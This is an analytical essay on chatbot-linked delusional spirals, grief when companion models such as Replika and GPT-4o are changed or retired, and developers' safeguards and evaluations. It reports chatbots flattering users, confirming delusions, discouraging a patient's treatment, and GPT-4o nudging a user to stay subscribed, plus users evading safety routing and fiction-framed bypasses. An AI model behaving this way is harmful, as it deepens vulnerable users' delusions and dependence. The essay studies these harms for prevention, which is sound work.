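The best contrary evidence comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In a later experiment by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), conversations with an AI also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

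These results are evidence that people sometimes revise such beliefs, including when the correction comes from a chatbot. They also suggest that a specific answer to someone's own evidence can be more effective than a general warning.

A 20% reduction still leaves many people believing. Someone who rated a theory at 80 out of 100 would end up at 64. The experiments also differ from a delusional spiral in that the participants were members of the public, not patients in a psychotic episode, and the model had not spent the previous two months telling them that the theory was true. A theory about a president's assassination may also be easier to give up than the belief that one has been chosen to save the world, because less of the person's life depends on it.

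### Treatment that starts late

A person can lose time as well as money to a delusion. Psychiatrists call the period between the first psychotic symptoms and the start of treatment the duration of untreated psychosis. According to *The iHOPE-20 study*, seven systematic reviews have found that a longer delay predicts worse symptoms and more relapses, though the link may weaken over the very long term. *Services to improve outcomes in severe mental disorders* cites the TIPS project, which shortened the delay and found effects on how well patients functioned ten years later. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, which might arise because an illness that develops slowly tends both to be treated later and to turn out worse.

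Not every study has linked longer delays to worse recovery. *Effects of duration of untreated psychosis on long-term outcome*, a study of about 100 people admitted to hospital with a first episode of schizophrenia, found no significant difference in recovery between patients with short and long delays before treatment. A study of that size could easily miss a moderate effect.

Most of the patients that Bergson and colleagues identified were in their first episode, when treatment may do the most good. If a chatbot persuades such a person that nothing is wrong, it could delay that treatment. Shah and Morrin's patient refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department, partly because of what the chatbot had told him. The delay was short because doctors detained him under mental health law and he accepted the medicine on the ward.

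Chatbots might also shorten the delay for some people. The same patient later gave his prompt to a different model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. Researchers don't yet know whether chatbot users, on average, reach treatment later or sooner than similar people.

### Dependence and saved text

Some people go back to the chatbot after they know it harmed them. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums by theme. The main theme was addiction or dependency in 176 posts, and relapse, recovery and support in 153. One of the forums is for people who feel addicted to chatbots, so these counts don't indicate how common dependence is, but they do show that the problem often continues after people stop.

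Avoiding chatbots altogether can also be impractical. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), a poster on interviews with nine people, quotes one participant as saying, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." Another had tried to get help analysing the spiral from the chatbot where it began.

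The text of old conversations can survive too, so the safety plan for the 19-year-old who confided in Noah included deleting his chat history and turning memory off. Micky Small, a Los Angeles writer who waited on a beach for a soulmate ChatGPT had invented, says in CBS News' *These people turned to ChatGPT for information* that many spirals began when ChatGPT's memory expanded in April 2025. She may be right, but OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in the same month, so we can't tell from the timing how much each change contributed.

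Users can also keep text on their own computers, where a company can't delete it. Some participants in the study of 19 logs wrote coded messages meant to restore "their" chatbot in a new session. A user could paste such a message into a corrected model or a competitor's. It might not work on a model as resistant as GPT-5.4 was in the DelusionEval tests, but a less resistant one might continue where the old one stopped.

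### What broke the spiral

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, came to believe in 2025 that he and ChatGPT had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He warned government authorities in Canada and the United States, and began to doubt the story when nobody replied. He then took ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually answered that they weren't possible. When he confronted ChatGPT after that, it finally responded that none of it was real.

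Gemini may have helped partly because the conversation was new. A Gemini model did badly in DelusionEval, where it had to continue someone else's delusional spiral. Noshin and colleagues found that ordinary users also compare models to detect flattery, though this fails if both models flatter.

James was still trying to free his chatbot when he read about Brooks in *The New York Times* and recognised his own story within a few paragraphs. A man whom The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) identifies as Mr Thomas began to recover on a night when he was stranded and sleeping rough. In all three cases, something outside the original conversation started the recovery.

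Other people needed medical care. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, a student describes starting to sleep again in hospital, taking medication and going home within a week. The student had nightmares and flashbacks for a while afterwards, but caught up on missed exams and went back to ordinary life. Shah and Morrin's patient improved over two weeks on a ward where his care plan banned ChatGPT, then spent six more weeks in a private hospital. The 19-year-old's conviction weakened over about three months. All three received several kinds of help at once, so we can't tell from their recoveries how much difference restricting the chatbot made.

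Giving up the belief can itself be painful. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, felt deeply ashamed and had suicidal thoughts when he learned that his discovery was false. He is now in therapy. People who tell their stories publicly also face ridicule and blame, according to Futurism. Thomas went home with a relative's help, but months later he was still looking for work and trying to sell the van he had lived in so he could repay his family.

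Brooks and James now moderate the Human Line Project's support group, which had around 200 members in January 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* describes an online chat that is open day and night, so that members have people to talk to when they might otherwise return to a chatbot. The group also holds four video meetings a week. Members say in Futurism's *Reality Check* that the group has pulled several people back from the edge of a breakdown. That is plausible, given how much James benefited from reading one similar story, but nobody has compared the group with other kinds of support.

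### How long the effects last

The closest available estimate of duration comes from the 84 of the 185 reports that said how long symptoms had lasted. The median was four months, and the middle half ranged from six weeks to nine months. Some of these people were probably still unwell when the report was written, so their symptoms would have lasted longer than reported.

Only eight reports mention recovery, while 30 describe continuing symptoms. These counts are a poor guide to how many people recover, because most reports mention neither, the form for relatives and friends had no question about recovery, and people who feel well again may have less reason to write. The raters also agreed poorly about which reports described a recovery.

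Neither Morrin and colleagues nor Bergson and colleagues followed up with anyone, so the extent of the lasting damage is unknown, including how many relationships people repair and how often delusions return. Even in Shah and Morrin's detailed case, only long-term follow-up could show whether the patient has bipolar disorder.

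## When does the correction itself do harm?

When the maker of Nadia's chatbot replaced the flattering model, later users got more honest advice, but Nadia lost the company she had come to rely on in the evenings. An update that helps most people can still hurt those who have adapted to the old behaviour. Suppose a new model raises the well-being of 99 users out of 100 by one point on some scale, and lowers the other user's by 20 points. The average change is

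$$\frac{99 \times 1 - 20}{100} = +0.79$$

A developer who looks only at the average will see a success.

Researchers can't ethically take away people's chatbot companions to see what happens, but companies have removed or changed popular ones for their own reasons. Three of these events prompted enough public posts to study.

### Replika, February 2023

Luka, a US company, makes the companion chatbot Replika. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with it, and subscribers could engage in erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that used to take part now replied, "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention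 hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, covering January and February 2023, and used language models to classify their mood. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, because people were posting more overall. The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point around the same date in 2022. Posts with phrases that suggest mental-health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

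The posts are good evidence of distress, but they don't show how many users it affected or how long it lasted. The automatic labels are also rough. In a hand check of 100 posts on serious mental-health topics, only 34 explicitly described a struggle, though 32 posts blamed changes in Replika for one. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that comparing posts from before and after the change can't establish causation.

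Two surveys of Replika users help explain why removing a feature could hurt so much. Among 101 users, the average person felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing different things on a 100-point scale. They gave Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. The researchers recruited both groups through Replika's online communities, which probably attract the most attached users.

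In an experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, again out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the old companion |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold and rejects the user | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back to the earlier version reduced expected mourning by less than a quarter. It also seemed to unsettle people whose companion had not changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference. In a similar experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's grasp of language raised expected mourning from 14 to 21. These participants were imagining a loss, so their answers may not match what people feel when it happens.

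### GPT-4o disappears and returns, August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. During the launch event OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as a legacy option.

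In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used one hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% expressed dependence on it for work or other tasks. Some expressed both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a "huge blow".

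*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. This fits many of Lai's posts but not the ones about work. Someone who has spent months learning to get good drafts from one model loses something practical when that model disappears.

Lai found that 27.7% of posts mentioning a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Mentions of lost choice had no clear link with the language of grief. Giving users a choice might therefore reduce their anger more than their sadness. This reading is tentative because the posts came from only 381 accounts and people write them for an audience.

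### The final retirement, February 2026

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in August 2025, even though users had about two weeks' notice.

This doesn't show that notice made matters worse, because by February the movement had had six months to grow, and this time the loss looked permanent. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, says the mood changed from protest to despair and mourning. In a funeral video for GPT-4o, one woman said she had wanted to cancel her subscription, but the chatbot had asked her to think of the new model as their child. The request may have comforted her, and it also kept her as a customer.

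Of the posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. The average account wrote about ten posts, so a fairly small group of committed people could have shaped these percentages.

### How people make sense of a changed companion

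Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied endings across several products. They gathered posts from five Reddit forums, including ones for Replika and Character.AI, and used GPT-5-mini to find those about losing a companion or having it change. They then read about 800 posts closely, in rounds, until new posts added nothing to their categories.

The model flagged 86,551 posts, or 28% of the usable ones. This is a poor estimate of how often people discuss such losses, because the two lead researchers found the subject in only 10% of a random sample of 500.

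In the close reading, users who named their companion and described it as a partner tended to express the most intense grief. Many of them saw the companion as separate from the company's software, so they saw an update as something the company had done to a companion who still existed. Those who thought the change was reversible often tried repeatedly to undo it. One user kept loading old conversations and letters into new chats, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and described being unable to stop. Users who had chosen to end the relationship seemed to move on more easily.

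That last finding is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. A table in the paper lists repeated attempts at fixing as a common response in all seven patterns, including the endings users chose. People who can decide to leave may also have been less dependent in the first place.

Still, the finding about reversibility is a reason to be cautious about restoring a model after protests. Replika's old behaviour came back after seven weeks, and GPT-4o came back after a few days. Both returns ended a loss, but they also gave users reason to believe the next loss would be temporary.

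Other people's reactions can add to the pain. Psychologists use the term disenfranchised grief for mourning that others don't regard as legitimate, which leaves the mourner with little support. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) applies this idea to lost chatbots and robots. It adds that these losses, unlike many human ones, are unannounced and offer no possibility of reunion. That is too sweeping, since GPT-4o came back once and left with notice the second time. The point about stigma is stronger. According to Wu, an OpenAI employee publicly wrote of GPT-4o in November 2025, "I hope it dies soon". A person mourning the model could read that as contempt from the people responsible.

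A sudden removal could also seem to confirm some users' delusions. Several people in the study of 19 chat logs already feared that a company would erase their chatbot.

### Refusals and hotline messages

A safeguard can cause a smaller version of the same loss in the middle of a conversation. Suppose a man tells his companion chatbot that he doesn't want to live, and it drops its usual warm tone and replies with a standard paragraph containing a telephone number. The number might save his life, but he might also conclude that even the chatbot has had enough of him, and say nothing the next time he feels this way.

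The closest evidence comes from Replika. Its users described the abrupt "let's change the subject" as rejection, and participants in the experiment who imagined a cold companion expected to mourn much more. Neither result concerns a message about suicide, so applying them to hotline messages is an analogy. The analogy supports giving the hotline number more warmly, but it doesn't support leaving the number out.

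Vulnerable users also want different things. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies, and they argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. But one user in their data, who had health anxiety, wanted more resistance, complaining that ChatGPT gave them illness statistics without question and left them "stuck in the cycle". The replies people seek don't always help them, and we can't tell from Reddit comments which replies left anyone better off.

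### Switching models during a conversation

In September 2025 OpenAI began a different kind of safeguard, announcing that ChatGPT could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional.

There is a good case for switching to a different model mid-conversation. A chatbot's earlier replies tend to make it continue in the same way, and some newer models did much better than GPT-4o when researchers gave them the same troubled conversations. But the switch comes when the user has just disclosed something painful, and the new replies may sound like a stranger's.

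About 8% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar interventions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote users who described their companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and found that people who thought this way often asked how to get round the restrictions. This suggests that some users resent the switch and try to defeat it. To find out whether it also prevents harm, researchers would need to compare what happened to people after similar conversations with and without a switch.

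### False alarms and alerts

A false alarm can be trivial. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who triggered a red warning, feared a ban and typed a dramatic farewell. No ban followed, and the user remembered laughing about it with the chatbot.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. In the earlier example of a detection system, 300 of the 700 people it flagged showed no signs of psychosis or mania. If the system only displays a telephone number, those 300 lose a few seconds and perhaps feel misunderstood. If it contacts their parents or the police, it could reveal a secret, start a family conflict or frighten someone who already believes that people are watching him.

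Alerts could also discourage people from disclosing anything. Ifländer and colleagues argue, without presenting data, that systems for detecting emotions can violate privacy and lead people to police what they express. The argument is plausible for alerts to parents in particular, because Poonsiriwong and colleagues found users who described a companion as the only place where they could safely explore their sexuality, gender identity or mental-health struggles.

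Invented numbers show how much deterrence could matter. Suppose 1,000 people with suicidal plans would tell a chatbot about them. A supportive reply alone leads 40 to get help they would otherwise have missed, while an alert to a relative leads 100 to get it. If the prospect of an alert stops 60% from writing, only 400 disclose and 40 get help, which is no better than the supportive reply even before we count the harm from false alarms. If it deters only 10%, 90 people get help, and the alert is clearly better.

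Alerting a teenager's parents could have a large benefit in a case like Adam Raine's. He had told ChatGPT that he wanted someone to stop him, and an alert might have reached his parents. The same alert could seriously harm a teenager whose parents are the danger.

### Keeping the old model also costs something

The distress after a model is removed is much easier to see than the harm the removal prevents, because distressed users post about it, while users who were spared don't know that the removed model would have hurt them.

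Bowen Wan was still using GPT-4o in early 2026, months after OpenAI had restored it. If OpenAI had not reversed the August removal, she would have been using a different model, though it might have given her the same advice. Her parents' allegations remain unproven, but the case illustrates how restoring a model could put users at risk.

Evidence about companion chatbots is mixed. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed Reddit users who took up these chatbots and matched users who had not. Chatbot use was associated with more expression of grief and more focus on other people, but also more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, and a change in language isn't a diagnosis. De Freitas and colleagues cite other studies in which companions reduced loneliness, so removing one can take away a benefit.

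Protest is also an imperfect guide to whether a company should keep a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* relays one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. If companies kept the models that users protested most to keep, the models that created the most dependence could be the hardest to withdraw. The protesters' distress still matters, because people can suffer when they lose something they depend on, even if it was harmful.

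### Which way of withdrawing a model does least damage?

A longer transition may make losing the old model easier, but it also exposes people to that model for longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the model causes 20 severe harms a week among its remaining users, and that removing it suddenly would cause 100.

| Plan | Severe harms while people wait | Severe harms from the loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
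| Remove it today | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Give two weeks' notice | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Phase it out over eight weeks | 160 | 30 | 190 |

With these numbers, two weeks' notice is slightly better than immediate removal. If the model caused 40 harms a week, immediate removal would be the best of the three. The right choice depends on how dangerous the model is and how much the extra time helps, and nobody has measured either well.

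Immediate removal makes most sense when a serious fault is new. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, the update had been out for only a few days, so few people could have come to depend on it. GPT-4o itself had been available for 21 months when OpenAI retired it. If a company catches a fault early, users have less exposure to it and less time to become attached.

Lai cites studies of ordinary software in which people adapted better to updates they could opt into than to updates imposed on them, which gives some support to gradual change. Gradual change is harder with an AI companion, because a user whose companion becomes a little colder each week may feel slowly rejected and keep trying to repair the relationship. Running the old and new models side by side until a fixed date might avoid this, because users would know what was changing and when.

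Advance notice of a model's retirement gives people time to save their work, say goodbye and arrange other support. But a user in crisis could spend two weeks dreading the date. The 2026 retirement doesn't show which effect is larger, because every ChatGPT user received the same notice.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose several kinds of help with the transition, including records that users can export and chatbots that acknowledge a coming change. They also designed sample screens in which a companion marks the end of the relationship and encourages the user to message a friend. They haven't tested any of this, and they recognise that some users have no friend to message. Exported records might help a grieving user but endanger a psychotic one by carrying a delusion into another chatbot.

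A company that has already decided to retire a model could learn more by randomly assigning consenting users to different amounts of notice and different kinds of help, with an independent group overseeing the trial and crisis support available to everyone. If the model poses an urgent danger, the company should remove it immediately, without a trial. Otherwise, researchers would need to measure loneliness, sleep, suicidal thoughts and contact with other people before the announcement and for at least several months after the removal. They would also need to count harms that occurred while users waited for the removal, and follow users who switched to another chatbot. They should report results separately for the most attached users, because an average over all users could hide how the transition affected the people it was meant to protect.

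## What can developers change, and what has been shown to help?

Besides retiring a faulty model, a developer can retrain it, try to detect when a user is in trouble, change how the model answers that user, add limits to the app, and look for harm after release. Almost all the published results on these measures describe the chatbot's replies. Better replies are a good sign, but they don't show that fewer people came to harm.

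### Training the model on better replies

A developer that aims for something other than the replies users like best has to define that aim. OpenAI does this partly in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In October 2025, the company stated more explicitly there that its models should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, respond safely and with empathy to signs of delusion or mania, and pay attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides describing good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, and used them to train the model and measure its progress.

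More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to OpenAI's update of GPT-5. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated replies from different models or advised on the approach. OpenAI released the update on 3 October 2025 and reported three kinds of results later that month.

| Subject of the conversation | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians' ratings | Replies that met OpenAI's standard on hard test cases |
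|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o. The other two columns compare it with the version of GPT-5 from August 2025.

The estimates for real use come closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI gave no starting rate. A 65% fall could mean that undesired replies went from 20% of the total to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. It also defined "undesired" by the same guides it used in training, so a mistake in the guides would not show up in the results.

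The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found smaller improvements. The new model gave about 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis or mania than GPT-4o did. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was undesirable 71 to 77% of the time. That is only fair agreement, since two people guessing at random between two options would agree half the time. A model can't satisfy all the experts when they disagree about what it should say.

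### Why hard test cases don't describe ordinary use

OpenAI built its test of replies to users with signs of psychosis or mania around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That choice partly explains why the August version of GPT-5 scored only 27%. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the score does not mean that the model failed nearly three-quarters of these users.

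Some invented numbers show how far apart the two rates could be. Suppose that 500 of every 10,000 conversations about mental health are as hard as the test cases. The updated model fails in 8% of those and in 0.5% of the other 9,500. Its overall failure rate is

$$\frac{500 \times 0.08 + 9{,}500 \times 0.005}{10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Choosing known failures as test cases also tends to exaggerate improvement, as it did when Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on old transcripts.

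The addendum lists one possible downside of the update. The model's accuracy on a set of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and may mean little, but they are worth watching because training for warmth has made other models less accurate.

Models were known to do worse in long conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. A year later, according to Digital Trends, the company reported that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. At a failure rate of about 1%, someone who exchanges hundreds of messages while suicidal could still receive a reply that breaks those policies.

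### Did outsiders find the same improvement?

Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published a much larger outside test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, like creative writing or role-play about suicide. This weakness is serious because OpenAI claims that Adam Raine got past warnings by presenting his questions as fiction.

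Transluce made its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people seek mental-health support from ChatGPT and Claude. Both companies and Google DeepMind also let Transluce study how their consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces that most researchers test. SIM-VAIL and DelusionEval had neither the usage information nor this access.

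Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London had several chatbots talk to an invented user with symptoms of psychosis. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did much better. Together with DelusionEval, these tests support OpenAI's claim that its newer models are safer than GPT-4o, but they don't support the same claim for every company.

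A general score for health advice can hide such differences. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI, includes 332 about mental health. According to *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), 0.9% of those, or about three conversations, were about psychosis, while 26.8% were about postpartum depression. A model could mishandle every psychosis conversation with little effect on its average score.

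*Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a mental health test that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts and released in September 2026. More than half of the test's 1,215 synthetic conversations are about non-urgent problems, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Two experts independently wrote scoring criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Models had improved but still had trouble asking for missing context and judging urgency. Diario TI cautions against reading the scores as independent clinical validation, because OpenAI designed the test, used its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and published the results.

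### Rewarding what happens later

Training of this kind still scores a reply soon after the model writes it. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers would train for users' long-term well-being. They give the example of someone who keeps asking what a love interest's ambiguous behaviour means. It is reasonable to answer once that the other person is probably just busy, but repeating that answer for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship, even though no single reply would get a bad score.

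Three ways have been proposed to build a reward that would catch second-order harms. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. A developer could also train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The method that takes the most resources is to collect outcomes from consenting users over time and train the language model towards conversations that led to less regret.

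Such follow-ups could miss many of the users who came to harm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users come to harm, and that 10% of them answer a questionnaire a month later, compared with 40% of the others. The developer would hear from 10 harmed users and 360 unharmed ones, and would estimate that 2.7% came to harm when the true figure is 10%. A manic user is also unlikely to choose a mode that challenges her. Anderson and colleagues recognise that follow-ups can be biased and intrusive, and they have not run a trial.

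### Detecting risk across whole conversations

A filter that checks each message separately can't link a question about doses to the same user's statement an hour earlier that he wanted to die. It may also miss remarks that seem harmless alone but together suggest a risk. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan to recognise one such combination, in which a user mentions feeling invincible after going without sleep.

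OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way for ChatGPT to take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. When a conversation raises a serious concern, a specially trained model writes a short factual note called a safety summary. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious risk.

In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, these updates improved the rate of safe replies by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests where the signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% and 52% respectively. OpenAI again gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

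The summaries seem to have little effect on other users, since people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contain errors, and a mistaken summary could affect how ChatGPT responds to someone for a while. The work covers suicide, self-harm and violence, so Nadia, who was sleepless and spending her savings, might not have triggered a summary.

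A developer could also give the model less of the conversation. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did the most to sustain delusional content, so removing those replies might interrupt a delusional spiral, though they did not test this. Cutting the conversation would also remove warning signs, so the best design may keep those signs but drop the chatbot's earlier endorsements of the delusion.

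### Telling a model how to answer a delusion

Detecting danger helps only if the reply then changes. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Delusion* by simulating matching pairs of conversations. They based 30 fictional users on features of 40 reported cases. Over 16 turns, each user became more distressed and finally disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone. In only one conversation of each pair, the user also had a delusion about a sentient AI, an emotional bond with one, or a spiritual mission.

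Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, while four models with public weights did so in 41 to 61%. When asked to assess the user's distress, the models identified it about equally well in both versions, but some of the weaker ones did not act on it. In the final, most dangerous phase, the small model OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users to help in 37.2% of turns, but delusional users in only 8.3%.

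The researchers next tried to improve the four weaker models without retraining them. They added a step before each reply. Depending on the version, the model used this step to assess the user's distress, judge whether the user was delusional, write advice for its own reply, or combine an assessment with advice. They also tried a summary of the conversation and a fixed safety instruction.

Assessing distress alone reduced the odds of a reply that enabled harm by 64% in conversations without a delusion (odds ratio 0.36). When the user was delusional, the odds ratio was 2.69 times as large, so assessing distress barely reduced the odds ($0.36 \times 2.69 \approx 0.97$).

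Only one combination, in which the model first assessed whether the user was delusional and then wrote advice on how to reply, significantly reduced the confirmation of delusions. The odds ratio specific to delusional conversations was 0.40. As a rough guide, if half of a model's replies had confirmed the delusion, this would reduce the share to about 29%. The same combination nearly doubled the odds of directing a user to help (odds ratio 1.91). The fixed safety instruction also raised those odds (1.71), but its effect on delusions was not statistically significant.

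Summarising the conversation made the model less likely to direct users to help (odds ratio 0.61). It also appeared to make the model confirm delusions more often, perhaps because the model had just restated them in the summary. Developers whose systems carry notes between conversations should therefore record a belief as something the user reported, not as fact.

The successful combination depends on how well the model recognises delusions, which varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns without delusions, so a grieving person could get a reply meant for someone with psychosis. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a simpler method that gives the model a score for how delusional the latest message seems and an instruction to respond accordingly. A score may not be enough, since Aquilina and colleagues found that assessing delusions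 without writing advice had no significant effect on confirmation.

Safer replies can also seem more dismissive of users' emotions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 for dismissiveness on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Human raters agreed poorly on this measure, so the difference is uncertain, but GPT-5.5's results suggest that a model can be safe without being as dismissive.

All the users were simulated, and because they reacted to each reply, conversations under different instructions soon diverged. The researchers therefore can't separate the effect of a single reply from the effects of what followed. The method is probably most useful to companies building apps on the weaker models, because the two strongest had little room to improve on this test.

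Developers could also have a second model check each draft reply and rewrite the risky ones before the user sees them. In SIM-VAIL, replacing one bad reply with a safer one made the next few replies slightly better. A revised account of that work, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), includes the rewriting instructions, which developers could adapt. Using this method as a safeguard in a product is still a proposal. Checking every draft would slow the chatbot down, and the checker would sometimes rewrite replies that were fine.

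### A reply to a man who thinks strangers are signalling to him

Clinical guidance on psychosis recommends non-collusive empathy. As Aquilina and colleagues summarise it, the clinician acknowledges that the experience is real to the patient, avoids agreeing with the belief, and turns the conversation towards coping, safety and professional support. They cite research in which acute-care psychiatrists asked about the belief and its emotional effects but questioned it only cautiously, because a blunt challenge can make a patient defensive and damage trust.

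Suppose a man writes that for two weeks strangers on his street have been touching their collars to send him signals. A chatbot could answer like this:

> That sounds frightening, and two weeks is a long time to feel watched. I can't know what those people were thinking, but nothing you've described makes me believe they were signalling to you. People touch their collars when they're warm or nervous, and once something worries us, we tend to notice it more. How much have you slept this week? Have you had thoughts of hurting yourself, or of confronting anyone? Is there someone you trust who could be with you tonight? I can help you write to them now.

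In the first sentence, the chatbot takes his fear seriously, and "feel watched" describes his experience without confirming that anyone is watching. In the second, it declines to share his belief but doesn't call the signals impossible, because it can't see the street and some people really are being followed. It gives the ordinary explanations once and briefly, because arguing over every gesture might lead him to offer more of them as evidence and would keep the conversation on the signals.

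The reply includes a question about sleep because several nights without it can be a sign of mania and can worsen psychosis. The safety question covers other people as well as the user because he thinks strangers are targeting him and might confront one. The reply leaves the choice of contact to him because a relative may be part of his delusion, as Suzanne Adams was part of her son's.

The chatbot's next response should depend on his answer. If he hasn't slept for four nights or is planning to confront someone, the chatbot should urge him to get medical help that day and give him a local emergency number. If he accuses the chatbot of being part of the plot, it should neither agree nor argue, and could return to how frightened he is and who might come over.

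In OpenAI's own example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges his fear and writes, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It adds breathing and grounding exercises, suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a doctor, and gives a crisis number. The denial is blunter than the clinical guidance recommends, although what he believes is impossible. The reply is also long for someone in a panic, doesn't ask about sleep or what he might do, and ends by inviting him to keep talking. Both replies are illustrations, not results from a trial with patients. Aquilina and colleagues did not include delusions of persecution, so their results may not apply to either man.

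### Breaks, age checks and trusted contacts

Some safeguards don't depend on what the model writes. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after long use, which could give a person time to sleep or talk to someone else. Turning off memory can keep a delusion from earlier chats out of a new one. Both depend on the user's cooperation, and someone who believes he is about to save the world may not want a break.

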